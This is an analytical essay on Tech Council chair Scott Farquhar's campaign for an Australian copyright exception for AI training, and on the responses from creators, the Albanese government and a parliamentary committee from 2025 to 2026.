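Farquhar set out his position on copyright at the National Press Club in Canberra on 30 July 2025, in his first major speech on AI since becoming chair of the TCA four months earlier. The government was about to host an economic roundtable with AI on its agenda (Michael West Media, *Embrace AI or suffer*, 2025), and the TCA was preparing a white paper for it.

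In his 2014 lecture, Farquhar had thought ministers could best help software companies by leaving them alone, but by 2025 he wanted the government as a partner in AI. He said most of the winners in software were already obvious by 2014, whereas in AI "the scoreboard" was still blank. He argued that countries that moved early could build a lasting lead, as Singapore had done by opening a container port before most of its neighbours (*Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia’s AI future* (2025), an edited text of the speech). His historical examples were all successes, though, and governments have also lost money by backing new technologies early.

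### The Press Club proposals

Farquhar's largest proposal was for Australia to host data centres for all of Southeast Asia. Australia has land and renewable power, while Singapore had once stopped approving new data centres because it was short of both. He wanted Australia to "export megawatts as megabytes". He said the barriers were copyright, a shortage of skilled workers and foreign customers' worries about sovereignty.

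To address the worker shortage, he asked unions to support "Tech Trades", qualifications of 6 to 12 months that would teach only the parts of an electrician's or plumber's trade needed for a job such as battery installation. A full apprenticeship can take four years, which few people can commit to in mid-career.

To address sovereignty, Farquhar proposed the "digital embassy", a data centre in Australia that would operate under the laws of the country whose data it held. A government could then use Australian land and power while keeping its records under its own law. He called the plan novel, although Estonia already kept backup copies of state records in a data embassy in Luxembourg. Farquhar's version was broader because he also hoped to attract businesses. InnovationAus' *‘Digital embassies’* pointed out that such centres would bypass local laws, including copyright. If Australia let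 private companies use them to train AI models, an American developer might get much of what a change to Australian copyright law would give it.

He also wanted every level of government to offer its services through APIs, which let one program request information or actions from another. The head of the legal software company Leap had told him that law firms automate much of their work but still copy and paste information into court systems, because the courts have no API. With APIs in place, governments could add AI agents. Farquhar imagined one, trained on every past planning application, that would help council officers decide within a week and give applicants their chances of approval within minutes. He thought this could greatly increase home building without changing any laws. That seems optimistic, since slow approvals are only one reason homes don't get built, and an agent trained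 on old decisions may repeat the bad ones.

Farquhar asked for very little new regulation of AI itself and proposed no new safeguards. He believed current rules were "broadly fit for the AI age" and said uncertainty about future laws was already deterring foreign investors. He wanted governments to remove regulatory barriers faster in health, education and defence.

He told the audience he had invested in MetaOptima, whose skin cancer scanner was one of his examples. But the published text contains no similar disclosure about Skip Capital's data centres. He also cited the TCA's figure of $115 billion a year without mentioning that Microsoft had paid for the research.

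### The case for an exception

The copyright proposal took up only a few sentences of the speech but drew most of the criticism. Farquhar asked the attorney-general to "urgently amend" the Copyright Act to look at fair use and a text and data mining (TDM) exception. A TDM exception would let software copy and analyse protected works, for example to train an AI model, without the owner's permission.

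His argument starts from the copying involved in training. Developers download books, songs and web pages, store them, and run them through software that adjusts the model. Copyright owners have the right to decide who copies their work, and the law of the country where the copying happens generally applies. Australia also belongs to the Berne Convention, a treaty whose members protect one another's works much as they protect their own. So if a company trains a model on computers in Sydney, Australian law covers the American songs and French novels in its data as well as the Australian works.

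Australian law allows copying without permission for certain purposes, such as study, criticism and news reporting, but none clearly covers training a commercial AI system. A company training such a system would need permission from the owner of every protected work it used, and Farquhar thinks there are far too many owners for that.

In the United States, the same company could rely on fair use, a flexible defence in which a court weighs factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. It could train the model there and sell it to Australians over the internet. Farquhar called this "perverse" because copyright holders earned nothing extra and Australia missed out on the data centre. He predicted that changing the law "could unlock billions of dollars of foreign investment".

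He is right that a strict rule in Australia does little to make companies pay for training they do in Texas. His comparison with other countries is weaker. American law was not settled when he spoke. In February 2025, a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair use defence in a case about a legal research tool. In June, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on fair use, but one also held that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated books, and the other warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Europe's exception for commercial data mining, which Farquhar cited, lets copyright owners opt out. He pointed out that two official Australian bodies had recommended changing the law, but they did so in 2014 and 2016, years before ChatGPT.

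The link to investment is also uncertain. Farquhar said that companies choosing a site consider construction costs, power and water, the law, skilled workers and access to chips, and that Australia does well on all of them. Most of his everyday examples of data centre uses, such as streaming video and rerouting drivers, do not involve training on protected works. He said copyright also discouraged companies from hosting models in Australia, but that is less clear, because running a finished model does not normally require copying all its training data again. A copyright exception might attract some training centres, but he gave no evidence that it would bring in billions of dollars.

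### The television interview

In August 2025, Farquhar defended the proposal on the ABC's current affairs program *7.30*. He went further than he had at the Press Club, saying that AI that mined or searched data was probably illegal under Australian law. When the interviewer asked about other people using Atlassian's intellectual property, he said he would object if someone used it to compete with him, but he thought it would be fair to use all the world's software to help people write better software.

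Many of his critics could accept that test and still reach the opposite conclusion. Musicians, illustrators and journalists object to AI training partly because the model can then produce songs, pictures and articles that compete with theirs. Software is also an unusually convenient example for Farquhar, because much of Jira's early code came from programmers who had chosen to share their work, while the creators who objected to his proposal had made no such choice.

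Capital Brief reported that the speech and the interview drew fierce criticism from legal experts, the media, creators and the wider public. In *Scott Farquhar’s AI copyright dilemma*, the technology journalist Chris Griffith found much of the vision inspiring but the copyright claim contentious. A few weeks later, at the TCA's summit, Farquhar raised digital embassies again. He said he had read 104 national AI plans, none of them from Australia, which did not yet have one.

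### The roundtable and the government's refusal

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent advisory body on economic policy, also raised the idea of a TDM exception in an interim report on data and digital technology, published in early August 2025. It asked for views without recommending an exception, but creative groups saw the request as a threat.

At the roundtable later that month, Farquhar reportedly discussed the issue with Sally McManus, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, whose members include journalists and performers. McManus afterwards described a breakthrough, saying the technology industry had accepted that creators should be paid. The TCA was more guarded, welcoming an effort to find a way for companies to train AI in Australia with appropriate protections for creators. The two sides agreed to keep talking but had not settled who would pay,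 how much, or whether copyright owners could refuse the use of their work.

On 26 October, three months after Farquhar's Press Club speech, the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the TDM exception he had asked for, saying this would provide "certainty to Australian creators". But she asked an existing advisory group on copyright and AI to consider other questions, including whether Australia needed a new system of paid licences for AI companies.

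### "Every single recording artist"

Farquhar raised copyright again on 2 June 2026, at an AI summit held by The Australian Financial Review. He said training in Australia was impossible without "some government change", because he would have to "cut a deal with every single recording artist in the entire world".

The same day, Annabelle Herd, chief executive of the Australian Recording Industry Association, called the claim "nonsense" in a statement from ARIA (2026). She said a developer could license around 80% of the world's sound recordings with four deals, one with each of the three major record companies and one with Merlin, which represents independent labels. Such licences can cover training worldwide, including in Australia, and AI companies were already signing deals with labels.

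Herd's answer refutes the claim as Farquhar worded it. Spotify does not negotiate with every musician, and an AI company would not have to either. But her 80% figure applies only to sound recordings, and a song usually has a second copyright in the music and lyrics. Large language models also learn mostly from text, including web pages by millions of people whom no company represents. Farquhar would have had a stronger case if he had talked about websites instead of recording artists.

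Anthropic made that broader argument to a parliamentary inquiry four months later, when its special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, said it was "technically impossible" to license every piece of content needed to train models in Australia. The Australian start-up Trellis Data disagreed, pointing to competitive models it had built. In the post *Technically impossible*, Sydney technology adviser Neely (2026) suggested that both could be right, because a general-purpose model needs far more material than a narrower commercial one. He thought "impossible" usually meant "expensive for us", and wanted the inquiry to ask how expensive. He believed that an exception moves value from Australian creators to mostly overseas developers, and that its supporters should defend it on those terms.

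Herd also accused Farquhar of seeming to want to "rip up the Berne Convention". That goes too far, since the treaty allows limited exceptions and the United States belongs to it. A broad exception for AI might still exceed those limits, because exceptions must not conflict with the normal ways owners make money from their work. As more AI companies sign licences, it becomes harder to argue that licensing is not one of those ways.

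Dean Ormston, who runs APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, disputed the claim about investment. In Mediaweek's *‘Receipt for robbery’*, he cited reporting that AI investment depends mainly on capital, energy, water and land, and he called the copyright argument "a negotiating position". Mediaweek added that no country had introduced a new text and data mining exemption since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that large data centre investments had gone to India, Malaysia and Thailand, whose copyright laws are just as strict.

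Those investments show that companies will build without an exception, but an exception might still make a difference, particularly to where companies train their models. In July, *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that AI firms including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars of data centre investment in return for a copyright carve-out, and that the governing Labor Party was split. This supports Farquhar's view that the companies care about the law. It also fits Ormston's view, since a company that would build anyway would still have reason to ask for a concession first.

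Ormston was just as hostile to a compromise being discussed at the time, which he called "a receipt for a robbery". Under it, AI companies would pay into a one-off fund and owe nothing afterwards.

### The Prime Minister's answer

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the government's fullest reply at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist has control, including over the price, and he called anything less "theft".

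Albanese agreed with Farquhar about Australia's advantages and also wanted frontier AI companies to invest there. Farquhar thought Australia should remove obstacles quickly so that the companies would come, but Albanese argued that they need land and energy, which Australia has, so the country could set its terms if it did so before they built. Who is right depends on how easily a company can find a similar site elsewhere, and neither offered much evidence on that.

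Albanese announced mandatory national standards for large data centres, and hoped to bring legislation to Parliament in early 2027. The next generation of centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connections, and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. He promised faster approvals in return. The plan meant higher costs for the industry Farquhar wanted to expand, but also the kind of certainty about future rules that he had said investors lacked.

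ARIA (2026) welcomed the speech, taking it to mean that artists would decide what their work was worth, "not the Government and not a technology company". Rowland said in a 2026 interview, published by the Attorney-General's Department, that the government still stood by its decision to rule out a TDM exception.

By the Australian spring, creators were less sure. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that Labor was considering letting companies train AI on local content. Stan's *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia* (2026) reported that in late September Beeban Kidron and Ed Newton-Rex warned Australia against an opt-out plan, which would let companies use a work unless its owner objects. They had helped defeat a similar plan in Britain. In October, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped*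 (2026) described a leaked opt-out plan.

On 2 November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, wrote to Albanese with "grave concerns". It understood that the government was considering statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas, though no draft law was public. Under a statutory licence, the law lets people use a work if they pay the owner a fee, and the owner usually cannot refuse. Extended collective licensing lets a body that represents many owners also license the works of owners who never joined it.

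Both proposals would largely solve the problem Farquhar described, because a developer would no longer have to find every owner. They would also require payment, unlike a plain TDM exception. The coalition still expected creators to receive a tiny fraction of what their work was worth, and saw the proposals as a reversal of Albanese's promise in July. It had a point about control, because an artist who cannot refuse a licence does not fully control the price.

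### The parliamentary committee

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also took up the question. In an open letter to Albanese on 13 October, it urged the government to change copyright rules so that creators would be paid and keep control of their work. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy before the committee sent it. David Pocock, an independent senator, feared that the inquiry was serving a political purpose. The Labor chair and her Liberal co-chair insisted that they were working independently.

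The committee's final report, released on 24 November, made more than 40 recommendations. The committee argued that rights holders should be paid when their work trains AI models, and recommended an easier way to enforce this, with penalties for companies that do not comply (Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). It also backed an AI safety regulator. Albanese had announced mandatory safety and security protections two weeks earlier, so both he and the committee had moved well away from Farquhar's view that existing regulation was broadly adequate.

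The opposition supported finding a new way to compensate artists, but the music industry remained against any change to the law, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), the royalty body APRA AMCOS did welcome the report's finding that creators must keep control. Its members already have a legal right to refuse, and a new payment scheme could weaken that right.

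The government has yet to decide which of the recommendations to adopt. A large plaintiff law firm is exploring a class action over the use of creators' work, according to *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026). If the case goes ahead, an Australian court may have to rule on some of these questions before Parliament legislates.
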